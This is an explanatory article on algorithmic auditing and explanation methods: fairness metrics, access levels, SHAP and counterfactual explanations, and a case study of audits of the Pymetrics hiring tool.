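# Algorithmic auditing and explanation methods for deployed machine learning systems

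## What audits check and where explanation methods come in

An algorithmic audit is a documented test of an algorithmic system against a stated standard. The system may be a model that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers, selects benefit claims for investigation or answers questions in a chat window. The standard may come from a law, an industry norm, a company's own policy or a claim in its marketing. Either insiders or outsiders may run the test. In a fairness audit, they compare the system's outcomes or errors across groups of people. An audit of explanations tests whether the reasons given for a system's outputs match what the system used to produce them. Auditors use explanation methods in both kinds of audit to work out which inputs, or which features inside a model, produced an output.

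Researchers define an algorithmic audit in different ways. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, require only a systematic evaluation against criteria fixed in advance. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, add independence, a specific target and the aim of holding someone to account, so a company's own team qualifies only if it works separately from the engineers who built the system. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes a kind of audit that also requires formal access to the system and a definite outcome such as pass or fail. Most well-known investigations by journalists would not qualify. Everyday usage is much looser, and Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, observed that people now apply the word to almost any empirical study of an algorithm.

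The stated standard is probably the hardest of these conditions to do without. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes the outside privacy assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission often requires of companies after a settlement. The assessors measure a company against its own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts ruled against several of its services during the same period.

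### From housing tests to algorithm audits

Researchers used audits to study discrimination before anyone audited algorithms. According to Vecchione and colleagues, American civic organizations worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to measure racial discrimination. No statute yet protected civil rights, so these groups could rely only on evidence and persuasion. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large in-person studies in which testers posed as prospective tenants and buyers. Researchers matched the testers as closely as they could on everything except race, but they could not control every difference between two people.

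Correspondence studies got round this by replacing the people with paper. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with invented resumes, and gave each resume either a very white-sounding or a very African-American-sounding name. White names received 50 percent more callbacks. According to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, an applicant with a white name had to send about 10 resumes to get one callback, and an applicant with an African-American name about 15. (Vecchione and colleagues report the result as Black applicants being 50% less likely to get a callback. That overstates it; 10 against 15 works out to a third less likely.)

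Around 2010 researchers began running similar tests on software. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney compared the ads that Google showed for different names. Ads hinting that the person had been arrested were 25% more likely to appear with a Black-sounding name than with a white-sounding one, according to course slides from Penn HCI. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed a general programme of algorithm audits. It opens with the case of SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines built and then tuned to list its own flights first. The airline's president told Congress that this preferential display was the reason for building the system. In 1984 US regulators responded by requiring every reservation system to disclose its ranking criteria on request.

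Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure of this kind would go far with modern software. No line of code reads "if the applicant is not white, discriminate", and harmful behaviour may arise only when an algorithm meets a particular set of data. Reddit had published part of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that part did. So besides the code audit they described four designs that start from a system's behaviour:

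- surveying users, or collecting what a platform showed them
- scraping, where a script sends repeated queries and records the results
- "sock puppets", where programs pose as users with chosen characteristics
- crowdsourcing, where paid or volunteer humans do the same job

They preferred the last, partly because they feared that US computer fraud law covered scripts and fake accounts but not real people using a website. They also saw that algorithm audits had a different purpose from the housing studies. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, so individual landlords mattered little. An algorithm audit usually targets one company, which makes it more like investigative reporting, and the company is likely to fight back.

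Auditing has since expanded well beyond field experiments. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from computing conferences and related venues between 2018 and 2022. Many auditors now analyse records of past decisions without running experiments. However, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes auditing in the older sense, as the use of experiments that control the factors behind a decision.

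### Who audits, and with what access

Internal auditors have the easiest access to a system. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, found that large technology companies commonly ran their own audit teams. Some developers follow a published procedure such as SMACTR, a staged internal audit done before launch. Companies seldom publish what these teams find, but in 2018 news reports revealed that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

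In a cooperative audit, a company gives outside consultants or academics privileged access to its system and often pays them. This arrangement makes the auditors less independent. When the consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, a candidate screening service, HireVue put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement, and critics said the company had misrepresented the results.

Independent outsiders, such as journalists, campaign groups and university researchers, have no contract with the company they audit. They have produced many of the findings the public has heard of, but their access is limited. According to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), they may have to rely on publicly available data. Birhane and colleagues add that these auditors risk retaliation from the companies they study.

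Some audits are required by law. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, and the UK's Online Safety Act lets the regulator Ofcom carry out its own audits. The EU's AI Act provides for conformity assessments of high-risk systems before they go on the market, in some cases by outside organisations called notified bodies. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

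The labels "internal" and "external" are unreliable because papers define them differently. Cen and Alur call an auditor "external" if the company hires one from outside. Birhane and colleagues call the same auditor "internal" because it has a contract with the company, and they apply the word even to the independent auditors under the Digital Services Act. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) avoids the conflict by calling the developer a first party, its contractors second parties, and organizations with no contract third parties.

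Access comes in degrees. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the following scheme.

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit inputs and see outputs, nothing more |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities a model gives to possible outputs |
| White-box | Inspect the model itself, including its parameters and internal activity, and train it further |
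| Outside-the-box | See the surroundings: training data, documentation, deployment details, the developer's own test results |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Any set of queries covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and a developer who knows the test in advance can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. It is also hard to tell from a bad output alone what went wrong. When they wrote in January 2024, voluntary outside audits of the leading AI systems had mostly been limited to black-box access.

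Cen and Alur point out that the same training data, training procedure or model design can yield many different models. An auditor therefore cannot establish how the finished system behaves from these alone, but can do so by querying it. They treat this black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. They accept that some audits need more, but doubt that auditors often need access to the entire development pipeline.

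These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Queries alone can show that a hiring tool gives women lower scores, but they can rarely show why or rule out the same behaviour on untested inputs. Auditors who get access to records face a separate risk. *Access Denied* (2025) warns that an organisation can alter its data before handing them over, or alter the explanations of discriminatory predictions to make them look fair.

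### What auditors look at

Much auditing work concerns accuracy, particularly whether a system is less accurate for some groups than for others. Even a simple accuracy test involves choices. The American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face recognition product on members of Congress and found that it wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers should have used a 99% confidence threshold, as it recommended for public safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used the product's default of 80%. Vecchione and colleagues side with the ACLU on the ground that audits are most useful when they reflect actual conditions of use, and there is good reason to think police departments do not always use the recommended threshold.

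The simplest thing to check is the selection rate, the share of each group that got the job interview, the loan or the advertisement. Other auditors examine training data. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, a widely used collection of pictures, withdrew it after one such audit. Some auditors review how a developer managed risks and recorded decisions, or interview the people a system affects. One study in the collection of Birhane and colleagues audited child welfare algorithms through workshops with families and front-line workers. Where a company gives reasons for its decisions, an auditor can check whether the reasons are true.

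A survey by Bandy, cited in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), sorts the problems that public audits have uncovered into discrimination, distortion, exploitation and misjudgement.

### Measuring fairness: selection and error

The usual measure for selection is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group:

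$$\text{impact ratio}_g = \frac{\text{selected}_g \,/\, \text{applicants}_g}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. In the resume experiment, one group of resumes got one callback in 10 and the other got one in 15, so the impact ratio is $(1/15)/(1/10) = 0.67$, well below 0.8.

The impact ratio is based on the legal idea of adverse impact, or disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking procedure disadvantages a protected group. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) recounts that the US Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* that such discrimination can occur without any intent. Lawyers call intentional discrimination "disparate treatment". A low impact ratio is weak evidence by itself because it doesn't account for qualifications and means little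 when the groups are tiny. For example, selecting 2 out of 4 people from one group and 3 out of 4 from another also gives 0.67.

Error rates bring in what actually happened afterwards. Suppose a model flags people as high risk. For each group, the auditor computes

$$\text{false positive rate}_g = \frac{FP_g}{FP_g + TN_g}, \qquad \text{false negative rate}_g = \frac{FN_g}{FN_g + TP_g}$$

where $FP$ counts people whom the model flagged wrongly, $TN$ those it rightly left alone, $FN$ those it missed and $TP$ those it flagged rightly. The false positive rate is the share of harmless people who got a flag anyway. A system has equal error rates, a condition that researchers call equalized odds, if both rates are the same in every group. ProPublica, a group of investigative journalists, made this measure famous in 2016 with its analysis of a score that US courts used to predict reoffending. Among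 defendants who did not reoffend, the score had flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

An auditor has to choose among such measures, because a system usually cannot satisfy all of them. For example, suppose 50 people in one group of 100 and 20 in another will reoffend, and a model catches 80% of reoffenders and wrongly flags 20% of the rest in both groups. It flags 50 people in the first group, 40 of them rightly, and 32 in the second, 16 of them rightly. A flag is therefore right 80% of the time in the first group but only half the time in the second. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* cites the proofs that equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal reliability of predictions cannot all hold together. This conflict arises whenever the groups' underlying rates differ.

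Error rates are also harder to calculate than selection rates, which require only a list of decisions. An auditor needs outcomes to calculate error rates, and a lender never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

### Families of explanation methods

Neither measure involves examining how a model reaches its results. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes three properties that people often confuse. Transparency is the availability of information about a system, explainability is whether humans can understand how it works, and auditability is whether someone can independently test it against a standard. A system that nobody can explain may still be auditable, but an auditor who wants to know why it produced a result can choose from a few families of explanation methods.

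Interpretable models, such as a points table or a short decision tree that sets how long a benefit is paid, are simple enough that people can read their reasoning directly and need no separate explanation. All the other families try to explain a model that nobody can read, which raises the issue of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed.

A surrogate model is a simple stand-in for a complicated one. LIME, a common tool, fits a surrogate to the complicated model's behaviour around a single case. Anchors, a related tool, looks for a rule such as "for applicants within these ranges, the answer is nearly always no". A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's yearly income had been 3,000 dollars higher.

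Feature attribution gives each input a share of the responsibility for an output. The widely used method SHAP draws on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who produced it together. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the score that the model gives on average when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known. The share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

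The term in brackets is the change in the score when input $i$ becomes known. The fraction in front averages that change over every order in which the inputs could become known.

With two inputs there are only two orders, so the sum is easy to do by hand. Say a credit model gives the average applicant a score of 0.30, where higher is better. For one applicant, the score is 0.20 with only income known, 0.15 with only postal code known, and 0.10 with both.

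| Order | Change due to income | Change due to postal code |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 | 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 |
| Postal code first | 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05 | 0.15 − 0.30 = −0.15 |
| Average | −0.075 | −0.125 |

The two shares add up to −0.20, the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. Postal code lowered the score more than income did.

"Only income known" means that the method fills in the postal code from some reference population, and a different population would give different attributions. The attributions also don't show whether an input decided the case. If the lender approves scores of 0.18 and above, this income would have passed on average across postal codes, at 0.20, so in that sense postal code was decisive. If the cut-off is 0.25, the same income would have failed on average too, but the attributions are still −0.075 and −0.125.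 *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that the size of attributions failed to identify the hiring decisions that bias had changed. Its method separates proxies, which are inputs that stand in for something else as a postal code can for race, from legitimate qualifications. It then changes the proxies and checks whether the decision changes.

### Instrument, object of the check, search for a cause

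Explanations enter audits in three roles, and the role determines how far an auditor has to trust them.

Explanations can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose an auditor wants to find out whether a loan model uses postal code. Without explanations, the auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in postal code until a pair gets different decisions. If one pair in a hundred would show a difference, it takes about 300 pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, proved that one query is enough for a linear model, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a cut-off, if each decision comes with a counterfactual explanation. This explanation is the nearest application on the other side of the cut-off, and it differs from the original in proportion to the weights. The postal code therefore changes if and only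 if the model uses it.

Other explanations helped less. Anchors gave no advantage in the worst case, although typical anchors reduced the number of queries in experiments on standard datasets. Human reviewers can also use explanations to look for biased decisions, and *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) tested this use on a small scale.

Yadav and colleagues assume in these proofs that the company answers truthfully. Many organisations give reasons to the people they make decisions about, and US lenders must do so by law when they refuse credit. The truth of these explanations is often in doubt, so they become what the audit checks. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) point out that a company controls both its model and the software that explains it, and that earlier researchers had already manipulated explanation tools into giving whatever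 account they wanted. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg asked whether outsiders could detect such manipulation by pooling the decisions and explanations that many people had received.

Their set-up treats an explanation of the decision on person $x$ as a region $R_x$ of similar cases together with a simple rule $g_x$ that is supposed to match the model $f$ inside that region. The natural test is to look at other people who fall in the region and count how often rule and model disagree:

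$$L(x) = \Pr\bigl[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\bigr]$$

The auditor then estimates the share of people whose explanations have a disagreement rate above some tolerance. This works only if the sample contains other people in the region. If a model has 20 unrelated inputs and an explanation holds for the middle half of each input's range, the region covers $(1/2)^{20}$ of the population, or about one person in a million. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the amount of data an auditor needs grows as the regions shrink, and concluded that in complex settings outsiders with only decisions and explanations can never verify the explanations. They think the only way forward is to give auditors more access to the model. Their proof does not cover SHAP, but only because a Shapley value comes with no region in which to test it. They describe passing their test as necessary but not sufficient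 for trust, since an explanation that passed could still mislead in other ways.

Once an auditor has found a disparity, explanations also help find its cause so that the developer can change the system in response, which is called remediation. Attribution can narrow the search to an input, such as the postal code above, but it cannot trace the cause further back. It will not show that the training examples came from an unrepresentative group of people, or that the developer trained the model to predict the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues see tracing faults to their source as a main advantage of deeper access, because an auditor with white-box access can tie a fault to a part of the model, and an auditor with training data and documentation can trace it to a dataset or to a choice that somebody made.

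### A fair lender with false reasons, and the reverse

A system can have honest explanations and still be unfair, and a fair system can have misleading ones. In a made-up example, two lenders each have 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B.

The first lender approves 50 applicants from A and 45 from B. The impact ratio is $0.45/0.50 = 0.9$, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Its refusal letters all give low income as the reason, but the model relied mostly on postal code. An applicant who reads such a letter may spend a year raising their income and be refused again. An auditor who looks only at selection rates will miss this problem. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that a system under black-box testing may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have objectionable biases in its reasoning.

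The second lender publishes its rule, which is to approve everyone whose income exceeds a certain amount. It applies the rule exactly, and its letters are accurate. It approves 60 applicants from A and 30 from B, for an impact ratio of $0.30/0.60 = 0.5$. This lender would pass an audit of its explanations but not an audit of its fairness, though the ratio alone does not prove that it broke the law. The fairness auditor would next look for a less discriminatory alternative, another model that serves the same business purpose with a smaller disparity between the groups.

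The tools divide in the same way. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* finds that group measures connect to a legal standard but don't identify the factors responsible for any decision, while tools that explain single decisions identify the factors but don't connect to a legal standard. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists the inability of after-the-fact explanations to certify a model as fair among the field's firm limits. Fixing one problem also doesn't fix the other. If the first lender started writing truthful letters, it would still approve 50 and 45. If the second lender replaced its income rule with one that approved 50 and 45, it would have to write new letters, and somebody would have to check them.

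## Pymetrics: a hiring tool audited in its code and then in use

Pymetrics, a startup founded in 2013, screens job applicants for large employers with short online games. One game measures risk tolerance by having players pop balloons. Others are meant to measure processing speed, trust, altruism or planning ability. A machine learning model turns the results into a recommendation, and employers with thousands of applicants seldom consider those it does not recommend.

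Outside researchers have examined this system twice with the company's cooperation. In 2020, one team read the code and concluded that pymetrics did test its models for adverse impact before using them. Another team later analysed four years of real recommendations and found that about one in ten of the jobs it could test failed the four-fifths rule for Black applicants.

### From games to recommendations

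Pymetrics builds its models for particular jobs. According to Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, the company's data scientists assemble three sets of players for each model:

- an "in group" of 50 to 100 people who already do the job well for the employer
- an "out group" of past players who resemble the likely applicants
- a "bias group" of more than 10,000 past players who stated their gender and race, with equal numbers from each demographic group

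The model is a support vector machine trained only on the in group and the out group. It finds the boundary that best separates the two. The version the auditors saw had 64 inputs, all measuring how a person played the games. Applicants score well if they play like the employer's successful staff, which is not quite the same as being able to do the job.

The data scientist uses race and gender only to test the model. They build models from different combinations of inputs, run each on the bias group and compare pass rates, looking for a combination that predicts well with little disparity. For example, if a model with every input had an impact ratio of 0.75, and leaving out two measurements of reaction time raised it to 0.85 with little loss of accuracy, the data scientist would leave them out.

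Pymetrics typically sorts applicants into "not recommended", "recommended" and "highly recommended", with cut-offs at the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores. It said it deployed a model only if the impact ratio was at least 0.8 at both cut-offs. If no version passed, its staff could reconsider with the employer which employees to use as examples. Pymetrics also said it retested models on real applicants after deployment and replaced any that failed.

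### The 2020 audit

Four computer scientists at Northeastern University carried out the audit and introduced the term "cooperative audit" for their approach. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university. It paid in full before seeing any findings, so payment could not depend on a good result. The auditors did not tell pymetrics in advance how they would test the system, and they could publish whatever they found after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. They also put the contract and budget online.

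Pymetrics kept some control over what the public could learn. A non-disclosure agreement covered its source code, data and internal manuals. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' original audit report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, leaves its section on model training blank at the company's request. The later conference paper has eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics, although according to a footnote those four did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

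The company supplied eight notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. One was a blank template, and the other seven came from completed projects for employers. Only one of those seven included its data. The auditors used this material to answer five questions.

The code correctly applied the four-fifths rule to all seven groups that pymetrics said it tested: men, women and five racial or ethnic categories.

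The models did not use demographic data, and the auditors found no obvious proxies for it, such as postal codes, among the inputs.

The auditors manipulated the in group to test whether a dishonest employer could get a biased model approved by supplying doctored data. Such an employer might submit only staff from one demographic group, or have one person play the games 50 times and invent the performance records. In some tests the search still found a model that passed, and in others it found none and the process could not continue. They never got a biased model through without the code flagging it.

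The software did not stop a careless or malicious employee from releasing a biased model. A data scientist could train a model, skip the bias test and upload it, and the production system would not run the test itself. To prevent this, Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors thought reasonable.

The auditors checked whether pymetrics had prepared its data in a way that could distort the test, concentrating on missing results. Players sometimes skip a game, and pymetrics filled the gap with the median result of all players. The amount of missing data and the way people played differed between some groups, so a common median might misrepresent some of them. But when the auditors filled the gaps in the test data by other methods, the model still passed at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile.

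Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, within limits they described at length. They had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and gender. They did not examine whether the games measure anything relevant to a job. They also left out the company's later testing on real applicants, which proved important.

### Why the auditors did not need LIME or SHAP

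Wilson and colleagues wrote that they did not use these explanation tools because they had the source code and training data, and because pymetrics used interpretable models. The second reason depends on the form of support vector machine pymetrics used, which the paper does not specify. The simplest form is a weighted sum of the inputs, and anyone with access can read the weights. Other forms are much harder to interpret.

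The first reason is stronger because the auditors wanted to know whether a fairness test existed, whether it worked and whether anyone could get around it. They could find out by reading and running the code. SHAP could have shown that slow reactions lowered a particular applicant's score, but not whether the company was comparing pass rates correctly.

So white-box access replaced explanation methods for this purpose. However, the paper does not report which measurements had the most weight or which separated the racial groups. Those questions became more important once somebody looked at real applicants.

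### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people submitted between December 2018 and December 2022. They applied to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, many of them very large. For the average position, Pymetrics models recommended 58% of applicants.

The results look acceptable when all applications are pooled. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio for Black applicants of $0.525/0.583 = 0.90$. Pymetrics' own researchers had published similar pooled results.

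Bommasani and colleagues argued that pooling was the wrong way to apply the standard, because US guidelines assess discrimination job by job. They therefore tested each position separately. A position showed adverse impact against a group only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. For the second condition they used a z-test:

$$z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_g}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{top}}} + \frac{1}{n_g}\right)}}$$

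Here $s_g$ and $s_{\text{top}}$ are the selection rates of the group being compared and the most selected group, $n_g$ and $n_{\text{top}}$ are their numbers of applicants, and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A $z$ of at least 1.96 counts as significant. This screens out differences that rest on tiny samples. If 3 out of 4 people are selected from one group and 2 out of 4 from the other, $z$ is only 0.73, while with 60 out of 100 and 30 out of 100 it is 4.3.

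Anyone who runs hundreds of such tests will get some significant results by luck. The researchers allowed for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the groups really had equal rates. The correction ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

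It then flags that result and all those ranked before it. For example, suppose four positions have p-values of 0.001, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30. Without a correction, the first three would be flagged because they fall below 0.05. The corrected limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so only the first two are flagged. The correction is meant to keep false alarms to 5% of the flagged results on average.

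Before the correction, 136 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Afterwards, 82 did, or 10.6% of the 772 positions (out of 1,746) with enough data on race. For Asian applicants, the figure was 47 of 883 positions, or 5.3%.

Some of the 82 positions were popular, so together they received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.9% of all applications from that group. Many of these applications led to a recommendation, and others would have failed anyway. Bommasani and colleagues calculated that another 11,513 would have succeeded if the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the rate of the most selected group. That number is still large, at about 7% of all applications from Black applicants, but it is a better measure of the problem than the 25.9%.

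(The share of Black *applicants* who applied to at least one such position was higher, at 30.7%. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers themselves, gives 26% as the share of applicants, which mixes up the two figures.)

The researchers also looked at combinations of race and gender, which the 2020 audit had excluded. About 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and about 35% of those from Black men went to positions with adverse impact against Black men. These figures can't be compared directly with the 25.9%, because the test compares each combination with the most selected one.

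### Missing data on race

About 60% of applicants had no race on record, and the test covered only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated theirs. Pymetrics had told the 2020 auditors that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey. The difference may be partly because some employers did not let pymetrics collect this information.

Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted total adverse impact, since they could not count affected applicants who had not stated their race, or positions with too little data. That seems right for the totals, but the percentages could be off in either direction. If Black applicants who played well were less likely to state their race, for instance, the measured gap would be too wide.

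An older internal study by pymetrics compared the company's own survey with demographic records from four employers and found that people's willingness to answer was consistent across groups. This is some reassurance, but only about 5,600 people appeared in both datasets, and the study covered only people who got the survey, which leaves out employers that declined to use it.

### How pooling hides a disparity

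Suppose two jobs each attract 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B.

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 for B |
| Job 2 | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 for A |
| Both jobs pooled | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule badly, but the pooled figures show perfect equality. The Stanford HAI summary illustrates the same point with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. In Smith (2026), *Q&A*, an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana says they found roughly this pattern.

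Dilution is a more likely explanation for the published numbers than cancellation. Only 4 positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, so there were few jobs like Job 2 to cancel out the 82 that disadvantaged Black applicants. In a hypothetical set of ten jobs, each has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. All ten jobs select 60 people from A. Nine select 57 from B, and the tenth selects only 30. The pooled selection rates are 60% and 54.3%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.905, so the total looks fine even though one job in ten fails. The real figures are close to these.

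Pooling by occupation hides most of the problem too. The following table shows the results for Black applicants in some of the groups.

| Occupation | Impact ratio for the occupation | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.87 | 34 | 14.7% |
| Business and finance | 0.83 | 115 | 13.9% |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 48 | 16.7% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.65 | 8 | 25.0% |
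| Sales | 0.94 | 64 | 3.1% |
| Office and administrative support | 0.83 | 41 | 7.3% |
| All positions | 0.84 | 772 | 10.6% |

The ratios in the table appear to be averages over positions, which would explain why the last row has 0.84 and not 0.90. Architecture and engineering is the only group with a ratio below 0.8, and it contains just eight positions.

This also matters for regulation because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, the official guidance on New York City's audit law seems to call for auditors to merge a vendor's data across positions and employers.

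### Why the models passed in testing and failed in use

Aggregation explains why Bommasani and colleagues disagree with the pooled results that pymetrics had published. It can't explain the difference from the 2020 audit, because the test that Wilson and colleagues examined applied the rule to each model separately, using the bias group.

The cut-offs don't explain much either. Bommasani and colleagues followed the company's advice and counted applicants as recommended if they scored above 0.5, which corresponds to the lower of the two cut-offs in the 2020 audit. A stricter cut-off would probably have made the results worse. Suppose scores follow a bell curve in both groups and group B averages a fifth of a standard deviation less than group A. If half of group A passes, 42% of group B does, and the ratio of 0.84 meets the four-fifths rule. If only 30% of group A passes, about 23% of group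 B does, and the ratio drops to 0.78, which violates the rule.

The two studies don't contradict each other because they differ in scope. Wilson and colleagues checked that a procedure existed and worked as described, and they tested its results on data from a single project. They did not claim to measure what happened to applicants at hundreds of employers. One of their seven completed notebooks contained extensive changes requested by a client, and they said their conclusions didn't cover customised models. Bommasani and colleagues do not separate customised models from standard ones, so some of the 82 positions may have used models that the audit's conclusions didn't cover.

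The most plausible remaining cause is the difference between the bias group and the people who applied for the job. The bias group consisted of volunteers who had applied for other jobs in the past, with equal numbers from each demographic group. Pymetrics matched them to a new job by language, platform and occasionally region. The applicants for a trading job in London may differ from that group in ways that also differ by race. Even if nobody skips the test or makes a mistake, a model might pass 50% of white and 43% of Black players in the bias group, for a ratio of 0.86, and then pass 60% of white and 45% of Black applicants for the job, for a ratio of 0.75.

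Wilson and colleagues saw this risk but couldn't audit the make-up of the bias group directly. They regarded the company's later testing on real applicants as a reasonable safeguard. They did not audit that testing, and Bommasani and colleagues do not report whether it flagged any of the 82 positions. Pymetrics may have replaced the models for some of those positions during the four years. It may also have missed the problem, or lacked the data on race needed to detect it.

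Testing a hiring model before deployment can stop a bad model before it harms anyone, but the testers have to guess who will apply. They can test it on real applicants only once it is in use and has already screened them. The pymetrics case suggests that a pre-deployment audit should at least check whether someone is also testing the model in use.

### What the games pick up

Neither study shows why a particular game result would disadvantage Black or Asian applicants. In the interview with Smith, Bana stresses that the researchers have no causal evidence, but she guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. In the balloon game, for example, a person living near the poverty line may have a very different attitude to risk from someone who has never missed a meal. She also suspects that the employees used to train the models were not very diverse.

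Some evidence in the 2020 audit fits the guess. While studying missing data, Wilson and colleagues compared how different groups played. Each comparison between racial groups covered a single game measurement, and 17.5% of these comparisons showed a significant difference under one statistical test and 33.4% under another. So the inputs carried some information about race, even though race was not one of them. Wilson and colleagues don't report which measurements differed or whether the model relied on them.

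With access to the model, an auditor could take this further. If the score is a weighted sum, the difference between the average scores of groups A and B splits exactly into one part per input:

$$\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B = \sum_i w_i\,(\bar{x}_{i,A} - \bar{x}_{i,B})$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of input $i$, and $\bar{x}_{i,A}$ and $\bar{x}_{i,B}$ are the two groups' average values for it. If risk-taking has a weight of 2 and the groups' averages differ by 0.1, it contributes 0.2 to the gap. If planning has a weight of 0.5 and the averages differ by 0.2, it contributes 0.1, so an auditor would look at risk-taking first.

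Even this would only show where the disparity arises, not why the groups play differently or whether people who take more risks in a balloon game are better at the job. Wilson and colleagues saw a confidential presentation on whether the games predict performance, and urged pymetrics to publish the results. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models picked them, and they also could not say whether a less discriminatory alternative was available. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants past the screening stage and see how they do, which would provide some of the missing evidence.

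### Repeated rejection

Bommasani and colleagues also asked about "algorithmic monoculture", the question that gave their paper its title. The term describes many employers relying on the same or similar algorithms, which may shut the same people out of jobs at all of them.

Applicants could take the Pymetrics games only once every 330 days, and Pymetrics reused their results for any other job they applied to in that time. Forty-two models served positions at more than one company, so someone who applied to two companies that shared a model would get the same score at both.

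Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation at all. Among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. To judge whether this was more than chance, the researchers calculated how often it would happen if the decisions were independent:

$$P(\text{rejected by all } k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} (1 - s_j)$$

where $s_j$ is the selection rate of position $j$. At the average rejection rate of about 42%, four independent decisions would all go against roughly 3% of applicants. The researchers used the actual rate for each position, and the observed rate of repeated rejection was significantly above this baseline for every number of applications.

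They then had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, and got usable results for 939 people. Even the least successful person got recommendations from 52 models. But an applicant would have to apply to about 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

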